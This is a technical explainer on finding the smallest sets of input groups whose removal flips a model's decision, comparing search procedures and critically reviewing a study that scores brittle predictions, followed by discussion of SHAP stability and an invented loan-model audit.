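With G groups and a beam width of B, beam search evaluates at most G + B(G − 1) + B(G − 2) + … sets. With a width of 1, it is the same as greedy removal.

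Exhaustive search by increasing size is the only one of the four that always finds the smallest flip set, if it has K groups or fewer:

1. Test every single group.
2. Test every pair, then every set of three, and so on up to size K.
3. Finish the first size at which some set changes the decision, to find all the smallest flip sets.

With 20 groups, there are 20 single groups, 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, so removing each of these in turn takes 1,350 calls. Including sets of four raises the total to 6,195, and including sets of five raises it to 21,699.

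| Procedure | Most calls for 20 groups, up to three removals | Flip budget in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, by one-step drop | 22 | 3 |
| Greedy removal | 57 | 3 |
| Beam search, width 2 | 94 | 2 |
| Exhaustive search | 1,350 | 2 |

For most loan models, 1,350 calls take little time, so exhaustive search up to size three is a sensible default for 20 groups. Exhaustive search becomes impractical with many inputs. Ramon and colleagues tried it on a model that predicted a user's gender from the films the user had watched. For a user with 34 films, the smallest flip set had six films and took 117 minutes to find. For a user with 151 films, the program ran out of memory after searching the sets of four.

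Exact solvers can sometimes avoid listing the sets one by one if the analyst has access to the model's internals. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) rates constraint programming the most versatile approach. It finds that MaxSAT, which satisfies as many logical conditions as possible, works especially well for forests in which each tree casts one vote.

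### The search on the running example

All three measures rank C first (with squared error as the loss for permutation importance), so a fixed-order search removes C first, leaving a score of 2. Removing A as well lowers the score to 1, which is just enough for approval. The decision changes only when B is also removed, so the flip budget is 3. Recomputing the measures after removing C doesn't help, because A and B then contribute one point each and the search must still remove both.

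A beam of width 2 keeps C and one of the other two groups, say A. Adding B to A gives a score of 0, so the beam finds {A, B} at size two. Exhaustive search finds the same pair after ruling out each group on its own.

The most damaging single group is C, but the most damaging pair is {A, B}, which doesn't contain C. A search that only adds to its previous choice will miss such a pair. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) reports that this often happens in a similar problem, finding the training cases whose deletion would most change a fitted result.

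One remedy is to prune the set that the search returns, which here is {A, B, C}. Restoring C leaves the applicant denied, so C can be dropped. Restoring A or B as well would bring back the approval, so both stay. Pruning takes at most one call per member and leaves {A, B}. When the original set contains several minimal sets, the one that remains depends on the order in which members are restored. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) notes the same dependence on order in a search for concepts sufficient for an image classifier's prediction.

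### Why greedy search has no general guarantee

The support loss of a set of groups is the fall in the margin when the set is removed. Support loss is monotone if removing another group never reduces it. It is submodular if removing a group never lowers the margin by more after other groups have been removed than it would have before. When both properties hold, a classic result that Bassan and colleagues use bounds how many more groups greedy removal can take out than the smallest flip set contains.

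The running example has both properties. Removing C lowers the score by 20 points at first, by 10 after A is removed, and by nothing after both A and B are removed. For whole-number scores like these, greedy removal takes at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/20, or about 3.6, times the smallest possible number of groups. In this example it takes 1.5 times the smallest number, so this limit doesn't ensure that it finds the smallest set.

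Trained models need not have either property. The mixed rule described earlier isn't monotone, because a second removal can restore the approval.

The drop in score is not submodular when groups are redundant. The earlier applicant has a score of 0.93 and a threshold of 0.80. Removing either the tax record or the salary payments alone does not change the score, but removing both lowers it by 0.23. If the model also has 18 other groups that each lower the score by 0.005 when removed, greedy removal takes out all 18 first, which lowers the score only to 0.84. It then removes the tax record, with no effect, and finally the salary payments, which lowers the score to 0.61. The flip budget is therefore 20, although the smallest flip set has two members.

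A beam search would need a width of 19 to find that pair at size two. Pruning from the full set of 20 would find it, and so would a fixed order based on group Shapley values, which are 0.115 for each income source and 0.005 for each of the other groups. An attribution ranking can therefore be a better starting point than one-step drops when groups are redundant, though it fails in the running example.

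Bassan and colleagues prove that, for neural networks and tree ensembles, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a flip set within any bounded multiple of the smallest size, even with a single fixed baseline, unless P = NP (which most computer scientists doubt). The result concerns the worst case as the number of inputs grows, so it is still possible to test all 1,023 non-empty combinations of ten groups. They also show that the chance of changing a decision, averaged over all cases, is monotone, and submodular if the inputs are independent. Greedy search then has an approximation guarantee, but the set it finds describes the model's decisions overall rather than the decision for one applicant.

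When the score is a sum of separate contributions from each group, removing groups in descending order of their one-step drops finds a smallest set whose removal changes the decision. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses the same kind of structure to find the smallest set that preserves a prediction. For models with interactions, *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) uses mixed-integer programming, with greedy searches as baselines.

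### A search that returns several flip sets

Fernández-Loría and colleagues use a best-first search, which keeps a list of candidate sets and always continues from the most promising one:

1. Start the list with the empty set, meaning that nothing is missing.
2. Take from the list the set whose removal leaves the lowest score for the current decision.
3. If the decision hasn't changed, extend the set by each remaining group. Skip any extension that contains a known flip set, and add the others to the list with their scores.
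4. If the decision has changed, test every subset of the set and record the smallest one that still changes it.
5. Return to step 2 until the list is empty or the search reaches its limit, which is 30 rounds by default.

Unlike greedy removal, this search can return to candidates it passed over, and it continues after finding the first flip set. In the running example, it still removes C, A and B in turn, but step 4 reduces the result to {A, B}. Every set the search returns is minimal (also called irreducible), but it may not be a smallest flip set, and the search may miss other minimal sets.

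Step 4 takes a lot of computation for large sets, since a set of 20 groups has over a million subsets. Restoring groups one at a time takes much less but can stop too early. For example, the earlier lender approves applicants with an odd number of the three groups. Removing all three leads to denial, and restoring any one leads to approval, so pruning stops with all three in the set, even though removing any single group would also have led to denial.

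The search can also account for costs by looking first for the largest change in score per unit of cost. Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest giving an infinite cost to characteristics that a person can't change. For outages, an engineer could give a higher cost to sources that rarely fail, so that the search starts with the more likely combinations of outages.

Ramon and colleagues compared an earlier version of this search with removal in SHAP order on 13 datasets of text and online behavior. Their version stopped at the first flip set and omitted the final reduction. For nonlinear models, the best-first search found a flip set of at most 30 inputs in 88% of cases on average, compared with 89% for the SHAP order. The methods differed much more on some individual datasets. On Facebook data, the best-first search succeeded in 70% of cases and the SHAP order in 90%. On data from a dating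 site, the median flip budget was 2 for the best-first search, 5 for the SHAP order and 19 for a random order.

The best-first search failed mostly when no single removal changed the score. It then picked an input at random, and often reached its limit of 50 expansions before finding a flip set. The two income sources posed the same difficulty, so an analyst who sees many one-step drops of zero should not rely on this search alone.

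When removing a few groups is enough to change the decision, searching for them directly can be faster than computing attributions. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) applied this search to segments (groups of pixels) in 100 cat pictures. The search took 2.8 seconds per picture on average, compared with 34.8 seconds for SHAP.

### Sets that are enough to keep a decision

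*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for the opposite kind of set, called a sufficient input subset. This is a minimal set of inputs that preserves the decision when all other inputs are masked. The method repeatedly removes the input whose loss lowers the score least, until none are left, then restores inputs in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold. The restored inputs form one sufficient subset. The analyst masks them and repeats the search on the rest, until the score from the remaining inputs falls below the threshold.

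In the running example, this gives two sufficient subsets, {A} and {B}, and one minimal flip set, {A, B}. If the score is instead A × B, the only sufficient subset is {A, B}, and the minimal flip sets are {A} and {B}.

If removing more groups never restores the original decision, every flip set must contain at least one group from each sufficient subset. So if there are three sufficient subsets and no two share a group, at least three groups must be removed to change the decision. This lower bound is a useful check on a flip budget, because finding a flip set shows only that removing that many groups is enough.

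Carter and colleagues preferred sufficient subsets partly because the effect of omitting a set depends on the inputs that remain. This objection is reasonable if the aim is a self-contained explanation. But an engineer planning for an outage needs to know about that dependence, because the other sources will still be running.

### Tests that grade attribution rankings

The deletion tests described earlier also remove inputs, but they do so to judge an attribution method. A deletion curve shows the score after each removal, and a steeper fall counts in the method's favor. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, used such curves to compare two sets of attributions for older men's predicted mortality. One set compared each man with the general population and the other with older men. The second did better, although replacing the removed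 inputs with older men's average values probably favored it.

An analyst who wants a steep curve can search for the removal order that produces it. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) used beam search to find such orders for a model that classifies film reviews. Averaged over the removal path, the model's output fell by 0.74 with the beam-search order, 0.61 with the SHAP order, 0.51 with the order of one-step drops and 0.22 with a random order. Widening the beam beyond 10 brought little improvement.

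Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, gave each method the same amount of computation on six text datasets. Their parallel local search, which looks directly for good sets of words, was the only method that consistently beat random search. The methods that didn't included LIME, a common attribution method based on local linear models. These results and the beam-search results are good evidence that searching for sets works better than ranking single inputs when their joint effect matters. But both studies optimized the size of the change in the model's output, and a large average fall doesn't always mean an early change of decision.

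Remove-and-retrain tests (ROAR) are less relevant to outages. The tester removes from the whole dataset the inputs that an attribution method ranks highest, trains a new model and measures the loss of accuracy. As with retrained ablation, the result describes the new model rather than the original. The test also evaluates many attributions together, so it can't show which failures would change one applicant's decision.

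Hase and colleagues instead prepare the model for missing inputs by adding examples with randomly removed inputs to its training data. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average and still lets a team test individual decisions. It is a good option for a team that hasn't yet deployed its model.

### Reading several flip sets for one case

A minimal flip set changes the decision only if all its groups are removed, but removing any one such set is enough. Several flip sets are therefore several ways to change the decision, not several independent reasons for it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe a card payment that a bank flags because it took place abroad and at a casino. Removing either fact would clear the payment, so each fact is a flip set on its own, and the flag depends on both.

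Counting how often a group appears across the sets can also mislead. Income was in five of the six flip sets for Loan 1 and the loan amount was in only one, but replacing the loan amount alone changed the decision.

If every minimal flip set contains a particular group, the decision stays the same as long as that group is intact, whichever other groups fail completely. This is because every flip set contains a minimal one. The conclusion requires a complete list of minimal flip sets. The six sets found for the household in the charity study all contained the average size of past gifts, but the search may have missed one without it.

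The size of a flip set is only a rough guide to its risk. If each source is down 1% of the time and failures are independent, both sources in a given pair are down 0.01% of the time. But if the applicant's documents and account transactions pass through the same gateway, a gateway failure removes both, and losing {A, B} may be as likely as losing a single source.

An outage that removes a flip set along with other groups can also have a different effect from removing the flip set alone, as under the mixed rule. To predict the effect of a particular outage, the engineer should remove exactly the groups it would take out and run the model once more.

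Only an exhaustive search can show that no set of groups up to a given size changes the decision. If removing each of the 1,350 sets of up to three groups leaves the decision unchanged, then the complete failure of any three or fewer groups can't change it for that applicant, under that grouping and removal rule. A greedy search that removes three groups without changing the decision rules out only the sets it tried.

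## Testing whether the measures detect fragile predictions

Searching for flip sets can take dozens of model runs per case, so a lender with many thousands of loans has to decide which decisions to search first. Cenacchi and colleagues tested whether the three measures can guide that choice by identifying confident predictions that don't withstand damage to their inputs. They also tested their own score, which did far better than all three.

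### What counts as a brittle prediction

Cenacchi and colleagues trained nine kinds of model, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, on seven public tabular datasets. Six datasets have two possible outcomes, such as repayment or default, and the seventh has more than two. They treated each original field as one group and used the training mean as the baseline.

They then damaged the test cases in three ways: masking random groups, dropping random inputs within groups, and adding a limited amount of noise. They called a prediction brittle if the model's confidence was at least 0.90 and at least one kind of damage changed the decision or removed at least half the margin. They fixed these thresholds in advance and used them for every dataset and model.

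Under the second condition, a prediction can count as brittle even if the decision doesn't change. Suppose a model gives an applicant log-odds of 4 in favor of repayment, a probability of 98%. If noise lowers the log-odds to 2, the probability is still 88%, but the prediction counts as brittle. Cenacchi and colleagues don't report how many brittle cases changed decision and how many only lost margin.

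Success was measured by AUROC (also called AUC). Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen brittle case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-brittle one, so guessing gives 0.5.

### Turning each measure into one score per case

The three measures produce a score for each group, but this task needs one for each case. For one-step ablation, Cenacchi and colleagues used the largest drop in margin from removing any single group. For permutation importance, they ranked the groups by how much shuffling them hurt performance on validation data, then scored each case's fragility under that order. For SHAP, they summed the absolute SHAP values within each group and scored the case by how concentrated the total was in the top groups. They call this group SHAP, but it is unsigned summed SHAP, not the group Shapley value. They don't give exact formulas for the permutation and SHAP scores.

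These conversions put the measures at a disadvantage. Brittleness depends on the share of the margin lost, but the one-step score ignores the size of the original margin. A case with a margin of 8 and a largest drop of 3 gets a higher score than one with a margin of 3 and a largest drop of 2, although only the second loses more than half its margin. Dividing each drop by the margin would have fixed this without extra model runs.

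Concentration also doesn't account for the margin. Suppose the log-odds are a sum of separate contributions from three groups, the decision changes at 0, and the reference value is 2. One applicant has log-odds of 3, with attributions of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Another has log-odds of −3, with attributions of −4, −0.5 and −0.5. The model is 95% confident about both, and the top group has 80% of the total attribution for each. Removing that group lowers the first applicant's log-odds only to 2.2, but raises the second's to 1 and reverses the decision. Using the signed attributions together with the margin would have distinguished these applicants.

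### The removal path, the collapse area and the combined score

Cenacchi and colleagues' own score starts with a removal path. They remove groups one after another in a fixed order by one-step drop, up to ten by default, and record the flip budget and the margin after each removal. The margin-collapse area is the average share of the margin lost along the path:

area = 1/(K + 1) × sum over k from 0 to K of max(0, (m₀ − m_k)/|m₀|)

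Here K is the maximum number of removals, m₀ is the original margin and m_k is the margin after k removals. In the running example, removing C, A and B in turn takes the margin from 21 to 1, then 0, then −1. The shares of the original margin lost after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals are 0, 20/21, 21/21 and 22/21, so the area is 0.75.

That calculation keeps measuring the margin of the original decision after the model's decision changes. Cenacchi and colleagues seem to intend this, because they explain that the area can exceed 1 when a competing class gains a large lead. However, their margin formula, taken literally, switches to the new decision.

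The combined score adds a test of partial failure. Cenacchi and colleagues degrade the inputs in steps of increasing severity and record the first severity at which the decision changes, called the degradation threshold. The score is

combined score = 1 − exp(−u), where u = (area + 1/flip budget + average of 1/degradation threshold)/3

The average is over the types of degradation, and a type that never changes the decision contributes 0. The exponential keeps the score between 0 and 1 but doesn't affect the ranking.

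The three parts of u are equally weighted, but they don't influence it equally. When the area is 0.5, the flip budget is 2 and the degradation threshold is 0.25, the terms are 0.5, 0.5 and 4, so partial degradation supplies 80% of u. This case ranks far above one that has an area of 1 and flips after a single removal but withstands every partial degradation, because the second case's terms are only 1, 1 and 0.

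### The results

The table shows the AUROC for each score, averaged over datasets and model types. The last column comes from a second test, which uses fields that are sometimes missing in the original data.

| Score for each case | Masking, dropout and noise | Naturally missing fields |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence (highest class probability) | 0.448 | 0.481 |
| Energy score | 0.511 | 0.552 |
| Random removal order | 0.504 | Not reported |
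| Largest one-step drop | 0.662 | 0.661 |
| Permutation order | 0.691 | Not reported |
| Concentration of summed SHAP | 0.718 | 0.696 |
| Collapse area | 0.756 | 0.748 |
| Combined score | 0.914 | 0.827 |

All three measures did far better than guessing and confidence, which is decent evidence that they carry some information about fragility, even in these crude forms. The differences between the measures are small and the conversions were unequal, so the results are weak evidence that SHAP is better than one-step ablation for this purpose.

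The combined score kept its advantage when medians, zeros or the most common categories replaced the mean baseline, with AUROCs between 0.896 and 0.911. Cenacchi and colleagues also describe a test of alternative groupings but don't report its results.

They also tested the parts of the combined score separately on a smaller sample of three datasets and three model types. The area scored 0.640, the degradation threshold 0.720, the flip budget 0.812 and the full score 0.976. The degradation term therefore can't explain the whole result, even though it can dominate individual cases. Stopping after three removals instead of ten raised the full score to 0.991, which suggests that long removal paths may be unnecessary.

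### A misleading comparison and conflicting numbers

In the headline result, the combined score improves by 0.405 on the best alternative, the energy score, which is 0.510 in the main results. The improvement over summed SHAP is 0.196, which is still large but only about half as much.

Energy wasn't the best even of the simplest scores. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.434 in the main results, which is worse than guessing, so ranking the cases in the opposite order would have given 0.566.

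The energy results also contradict the formula. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the energy score for detecting inputs unlike the training data. The score is computed from a neural network's raw outputs, called logits, because converting logits to probabilities discards their overall level. In one example, a familiar and an unfamiliar image had confidences of 1.00 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

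Cenacchi and colleagues instead reconstruct logits from the probabilities, so that they can include tree-based models, and center them at zero. This removes the information that made energy useful. With two classes, the negative energy becomes

ln(exp(ℓ/2) + exp(−ℓ/2))

where ℓ is the log-odds. This rises with the size of ℓ, as confidence does, so the two scores must rank cases in the same order and have the same AUROC. Yet on the two-class Adult dataset, the reported values are 0.523 for energy and 0.361 for confidence. They can't both be correct under the stated definitions.

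A second conflict affects the comparison with SHAP more directly. The collapse area has an AUROC of 0.590 (95% confidence interval 0.570 to 0.610) in the main results, but 0.756 in the comparison with the three measures. Both figures are averages over the same datasets and model types, and Cenacchi and colleagues describe the task in the same way. A different sample of cases seems unlikely to explain the gap, because the other scores hardly differ between the two sets of results; the combined score, for example, is 0.915 in one and 0.914 in the other. One possible cause is that the two analyses treat the margin after a flip differently.

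The area along the removal path detects brittle cases slightly better than summed SHAP if 0.756 is the correct value, but worse than all three measures if the correct value is 0.590. The study therefore doesn't establish that this area adds anything to a single round of removals. The evidence for the combined score is stronger because the study reports nearly the same result for it in both places.

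The result for random removal order is also hard to explain. This score is the average brittleness when groups are removed in random orders, a procedure that closely resembles the random masking used to label the cases. It should therefore predict the labels fairly well, but its AUROC is 0.504.

The study also estimates how useful the scores would be to a team that can review only 20% of confident predictions. The combined score found 91.4% of brittle cases according to the detailed results, but 88.9% according to the abstract. The energy score found 37.4%. Cenacchi and colleagues didn't include SHAP or one-step ablation in this test, so the combined score's practical advantage over them is unknown.

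### How separate the scores are from the labels

Cenacchi and colleagues compute the combined score from fixed-order removals and predetermined degradations, and they take the labels from separate runs with random damage. This avoids the most obvious form of circularity, since a high AUROC would mean little if the same tests produced both the scores and the labels.

The two are still similar because they damage the same groups of inputs and measure whether the decision changes or how much margin is lost relative to its original size. Masking random groups is much like removing groups along a path, and dropout and noise are forms of partial degradation. The combined score includes a term for each type of damage, whereas the SHAP score uses neither the margin nor any partial degradation.

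Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, showed that the ranking of attribution methods can depend on which method the test resembles. They compared three methods on a model that classifies film reviews, using the average fall in the predicted class's probability after changing the words each method rated most important. This measure is a forerunner of the collapse area. When the test deleted words, the method that deletes one word at a time came first, with 0.541 against 0.477 and 0.466. When the test replaced words with plausible alternatives, the method that also does this came first, with 0.391 against 0.378 and 0.324. The third method came last in both tests but first when the test blanked out the unimportant words, as that method does itself.

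The combined score is still the better choice for a team that expects masking, dropout and noise, because it resembles them. But part of its lead over SHAP probably reflects the choice of test, and the lead could shrink for other kinds of failure.

A secondary experiment provides more independent evidence because it uses true outcomes. Temperature scaling reduces overconfidence by dividing a model's log-odds by a constant. Cenacchi and colleagues divided by a larger number for cases with a higher combined score. Among the 20% of cases with the highest scores, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.071, compared with 0.124 under ordinary temperature scaling. The score therefore seems to detect some real overconfidence. Cenacchi and colleagues didn't try the same correction with SHAP or one-step drops, so it is unclear whether a simpler measure would have worked as well.

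### Fields that are missing in the original data

For the second test, Cenacchi and colleagues found fields with missing, unknown or special-code values in the original datasets. They replaced those fields with their baseline values in the test cases and kept the same definition of brittleness. The combined score's lead over summed SHAP fell from 0.196 to 0.131.

This test is more realistic about which fields fail, but less independent in how it makes them fail. The labels now come from removing whole groups and inserting the same baseline values as in the removal path. The test also doesn't use records of real outages, as Cenacchi and colleagues acknowledge. A field may be blank in a dataset because an applicant skipped a question, so blank fields are weak evidence of which feeds will break together.

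The scores are most useful when the failures are unknown or there are too many combinations to test. For a known outage, an engineer can instead remove the affected fields and rerun the model.

### The removal path compared with exact search

A fixed-order path can miss a smaller flip set. To measure how often this happens, Cenacchi and colleagues searched exhaustively in 2,048 cases that had few enough groups to allow it. The path's flip budget matched the size of the smallest flip set in 86.9% of cases and was too high in 9.2%. The average excess over all cases was 0.13 groups. In 2.9% of cases, removing some pair of groups changed the decision but the first two removals on the path did not. For larger problems, beam search found an earlier change of decision than the path did in 6.1% of cases.

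The first two percentages should add up to 100%, because the path's flip budget can't be smaller than the smallest flip set. Yet they add up to 96.1%, and all seven datasets have a similar shortfall.

For six of the seven datasets, the reported match rate also doesn't correspond to any whole number of matches out of the reported number of cases. For the Credit-G dataset, 216 matches out of 256 would be 84.4% and 217 would be 84.8%, but the reported rate is 84.6%. Averaging over models with different numbers of cases could explain these rates, but not the missing 3.9%.

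The agreement may also overstate how well the two searches match on decisions that can change. If neither search finds a flip set within the limit, both record K + 1, which counts as a match. Cenacchi and colleagues don't report how many matches were of this kind. The check still suggests that a single sorted path is often adequate when there are few groups. It is weaker evidence for models with many redundant fields, where one-step drops are least informative.

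### Ranking cases is different from ranking groups

The study tests whether a measure identifies brittle predictions, not whether the group with the largest attribution is the one whose loss changes the decision. A high concentration of SHAP values could correctly mark a prediction as brittle even if the values are concentrated on the wrong group. In the running example, C ranks first on all three measures, but the smallest flip set is {A, B}.

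Cenacchi and colleagues could have tested this with data they already had. For each of the 2,048 cases, they could have removed groups in SHAP order and in permutation order and compared the resulting flip budgets with the exact ones. They report this comparison only for the order based on one-step drops.

Other studies come closer to the question, but none repeats this one. In their freight study, Balfaqih and Arief removed the inputs with the largest SHAP values and counted changed predictions, but they used one ranking per model rather than a separate ranking for each shipment. Removing the top-ranked inputs had a larger effect than removing random ones, even when the baseline was random draws from the training data instead of means. With random draws, removing the top five inputs changed the predicted probability by 19.3 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 for random inputs.

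Mothilal and colleagues ranked the inputs separately for each case. When they let their search change the top three inputs together, it succeeded more often than with one input, but for some cases it still couldn't produce all the requested counterfactuals. Both studies rank single inputs and include predictions below 0.90 confidence, so their results don't show how well attributions identify the groups of inputs that a confident but fragile prediction depends on.

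As of early December 2026, the study by Cenacchi and colleagues appears to have no published replication or formal reply. They released their implementation, tests and precomputed results, but held back the full set of training runs until after review. A replication should first recompute the energy scores and the two values for the collapse area, because the conclusions about both depend on conflicting numbers.

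## Choosing a measure and reporting the result

With ten groups or fewer, an analyst can often calculate all the local measures from the scores for every combination of groups, but still has to decide which one fits the question.

### Matching the measure to the task

| Task | Run first | Then, if needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain one score | Group Shapley values | One-step ablation, if readers will ask about missing data | Readers treat the ranking as a list of what would change the decision |
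| Explain one decision | One-step ablation, recording each new decision | Joint removals, to find larger flip sets | The analyst stops because no single removal changes the decision |
| Choose which source to monitor | Permutation importance on held-out cases | Joint shuffling of likely substitutes | The average hides a source that matters to few applicants |
| Decide whether to drop a source | Retrained ablation | Retraining without everything the team plans to drop | Two sources that duplicate each other both look dispensable |
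| Prepare for an outage | Removing exactly the affected groups from the deployed model | A search for other flip sets | The baseline differs from what the pipeline inserts |
| Check reliance on a sensitive group | Changing the sensitive values in the deployed model | A test for proxies | The model never receives the attribute, so the result is zero |

Group Shapley values suit a model that outputs a score because they add up to the difference between that score and the reference value. If the model outputs a decision, it is more useful to know which removals change the decision. One-step ablation is the first measure to use for this because it takes one run per group and finds every group whose removal alone changes the decision.

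Permutation importance suits monitoring because a monitoring team is responsible for all applicants, but it doesn't account for how often each source fails. If bureau data is twice as important as tax records but fails a tenth as often, the team should probably set up an alert for the tax records first.

Only retraining shows whether the next model could perform adequately without a source. To learn why it could, the team can also measure the source's importance on its own. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes this marginal importance from the conditional importance that retrained ablation measures. *Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Symbolic Regression* (2026) warns that correlated inputs can score low after retraining in credit classification. A source with high marginal and near-zero conditional importance duplicates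 other sources, so the team can drop it only if it keeps those others.

For a known outage, the engineer can run the test in the table on a recent sample of applications to see how many approvals and denials would change.

If a model doesn't receive a sensitive group of inputs, such as sex, ethnicity or age, changing them has no effect, but other inputs may carry the same information. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) gives ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples, and notes that several inputs can form a proxy together. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) tests for this by training a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from the first model's Shapley values. If the classifier does better than chance, the model's explanations differ between, say, men and women. The explanations can differ even when approval rates are equal,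 because opposite effects can cancel.

Ferrara's test is strict because the Shapley value of any input that differs between men and women, including income, can reveal an applicant's sex. A positive result shows that the model uses such inputs, but not whether that use is justified.

### Uncertainty within one model

SHAP values can change between runs for the same model and case. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran KernelSHAP five times per case, each time with a different sample of 100 background records. For a neural network trained on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, two runs disagreed about the most important input in 42.9% of comparisons. The problem depends heavily on the data. On two smaller datasets, the usual top input ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs.

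The credit dataset has only ten inputs, so the budget of 1,024 covered every combination of them. The disagreement therefore most likely came from the background records, and evaluating every combination of groups would not have removed it. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but not more accurate. Confident predictions on this dataset sometimes had less stable rankings than uncertain ones. A fixed baseline avoids the problem. Without one, the analyst can use more background records and report how much the values vary between samples.

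Sampling the orders in which groups are added creates a separate error. Mei and Lin recommend reporting a standard error for each group, which is the standard deviation of its contributions across the sampled orders divided by the square root of the number of orders. In the running example, 100 orders would give standard errors of about 0.8 for C's value of 10 and 0.5 for A's value of 6.

Whether C really ranks above A is a question about the difference between them. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, estimate the number of samples needed per input as

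n = (z / (φ₁ − φ₂))² × (s₁² + s₂²)

φ₁ and φ₂ are the two estimated values, s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the individual contributions, and z is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level. For C and A this gives (1.96/4)² × (66.7 + 25), or about 22 samples each. The formula assumes that the analyst samples separately for each input. If both values come from the same orders, the analyst needs about 38 orders, because the contributions in each order must add up to 22 and a high value for C tends to come with a low one for A.

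Goldwasser and Hooker's test checks the ranked inputs in order from the top and stops at the first rank it can't confirm. They applied it to neural networks on five datasets, using 30 cases from each and repeating the SHAP calculation 50 times per case. On German Credit, the test could not confirm even the top input at the 5% level for more than a quarter of the cases. Allowing a 20% error rate raised the median number of confirmed ranks only from one to two.

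These results are for single inputs, and a few groups may be easier to separate, but the results are still a good reason to report close values as tied. The test accounts only for sampling error in the attributions, so a confirmed ranking can still be wrong for the purpose if the baseline is unsuitable.

### Variation between equally good models

Retraining a model can change its explanation without changing its accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets when models are retrained with different random seeds. If two inputs are strongly correlated and have equal effects, their order can reverse in half of the retrained models. A lender could therefore give income as the main reason for denying a loan after one training run and the debt-to-income ratio after the next.

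The paper concludes that SHAP-based audits for proxy discrimination are unreliable when inputs are correlated. This conclusion is too broad for an audit of one deployed model, because that model's use of an input doesn't depend on how other models would have used it. The paper does give a good reason to repeat the audit after every retraining.

Changing the type of model can matter more than changing the seed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP rankings from four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, using only cases where all five predicted the same class. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. On an income dataset, sex was consistently among the top three inputs for the logistic regression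 but not for XGBoost, a tree-based model.

The models in this study differed slightly in average accuracy, with 0.792 for the logistic regression and 0.827 for XGBoost. Their predictions also agreed only on the class, not on the probability. A further experiment is meant to rule out random variation in training by showing that XGBoost models with different seeds have a rank correlation of exactly 1.000. That figure suggests that the seed had no effect and the models were identical, so the experiment provides little evidence about retraining. The main result is still good evidence that a ranking from one model shouldn't be presented as a fact about the applicants.

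If the aim is to learn about the population, it helps to combine several models' predictions before measuring importance, as Paillard and colleagues do. For retrained ablation under squared error, they derive

error of the combined model's importance ≈ average single-model error × (r + (1 − r)/B)

where B is the number of models and r is the correlation between their outputs. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55, so combining the predictions first removes 45% of the error.

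In the UK Biobank analysis, models predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 people. Ten models combined had an R² of 0.62, compared with an average of 0.54 for the single models. The gain may be larger than usual because the models' settings varied widely, and some of the ten were probably weak. In simulations, combining the models before measuring importance also made importance rankings more consistent across splits of the data, but the improvement was barely visible for permutation importance.

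*The Attribution Impossibility* recommends reporting a tie where inputs have equal effects and averaging SHAP importances over at least 25 models, which it says reduces reversals below 1%. Because SHAP is linear, averaging the models' outputs and then calculating signed SHAP values gives the same result as averaging each model's signed values, provided the models share a removal rule and an output scale. The two results can differ when absolute values are used. If a group contributes +2 in one model and −2 in another, its value in the averaged model is 0, but the average of its absolute values is 2.

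None of this averaging suits a lender that has to explain the one model it has deployed.

### A short audit of an invented loan model

The following model, applicant and population are invented. A lender uses five input groups: the tax record, salary payments, the bureau record, the applicant's repayment record with the lender, and the application form. Each is either favorable (1) or not (0), and the pipeline inserts 0 when a source is down. The margin in log-odds is

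margin = 3 × max(tax, salary) + 2.2 × bureau + 0.4 × repayment + 0.2 × form − 3.3

The lender approves when the margin is at least 0. The applicant has five favorable groups, so the margin is 2.5. For permutation importance, suppose each group is favorable for half of all applicants. The tax record and salary payments always agree, and the groups are otherwise independent. As in the running example, the loss compares the model's output after shuffling with its original output.

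| Group | Group Shapley value | One-step drop | Permutation importance (squared error) | Decisions changed by shuffling | Minimal flip set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau record | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.42 | 12.5% | {bureau, repayment} |
| Tax record | 1.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 18.75% | {tax, salary} |
| Salary payments | 1.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 18.75% | {tax, salary} |
| Repayment record | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 12.5% | {bureau, repayment} |
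| Application form | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0% | None |

The bureau record ranks first on all three measures when the loss is squared error. One-step ablation gives zero for each income source, but removing both lowers the margin to −0.5 and reverses the approval.

A search that removes groups in order of one-step drop would miss this pair. It would remove the bureau record and then the repayment record, bringing the margin to −0.1, and stop with a flip budget of 2. That is the correct size of the smallest flip set, but two sets have that size, and testing all ten pairs finds both.

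The missed pair could easily be the more dangerous one. Suppose one data provider delivers both the tax record and the salary payments. If only the tax record fails, no decision changes, but if the provider goes down, the model denies everyone, including the 37.5% of applicants it would otherwise approve.

Permutation importance would poorly predict the effect of that smaller outage. Shuffling the tax record changes 18.75% of decisions, all from denial to approval, because some applicants with an unfavorable income receive someone else's favorable record. Applicants with a favorable income are still approved because their salary payments are unchanged.

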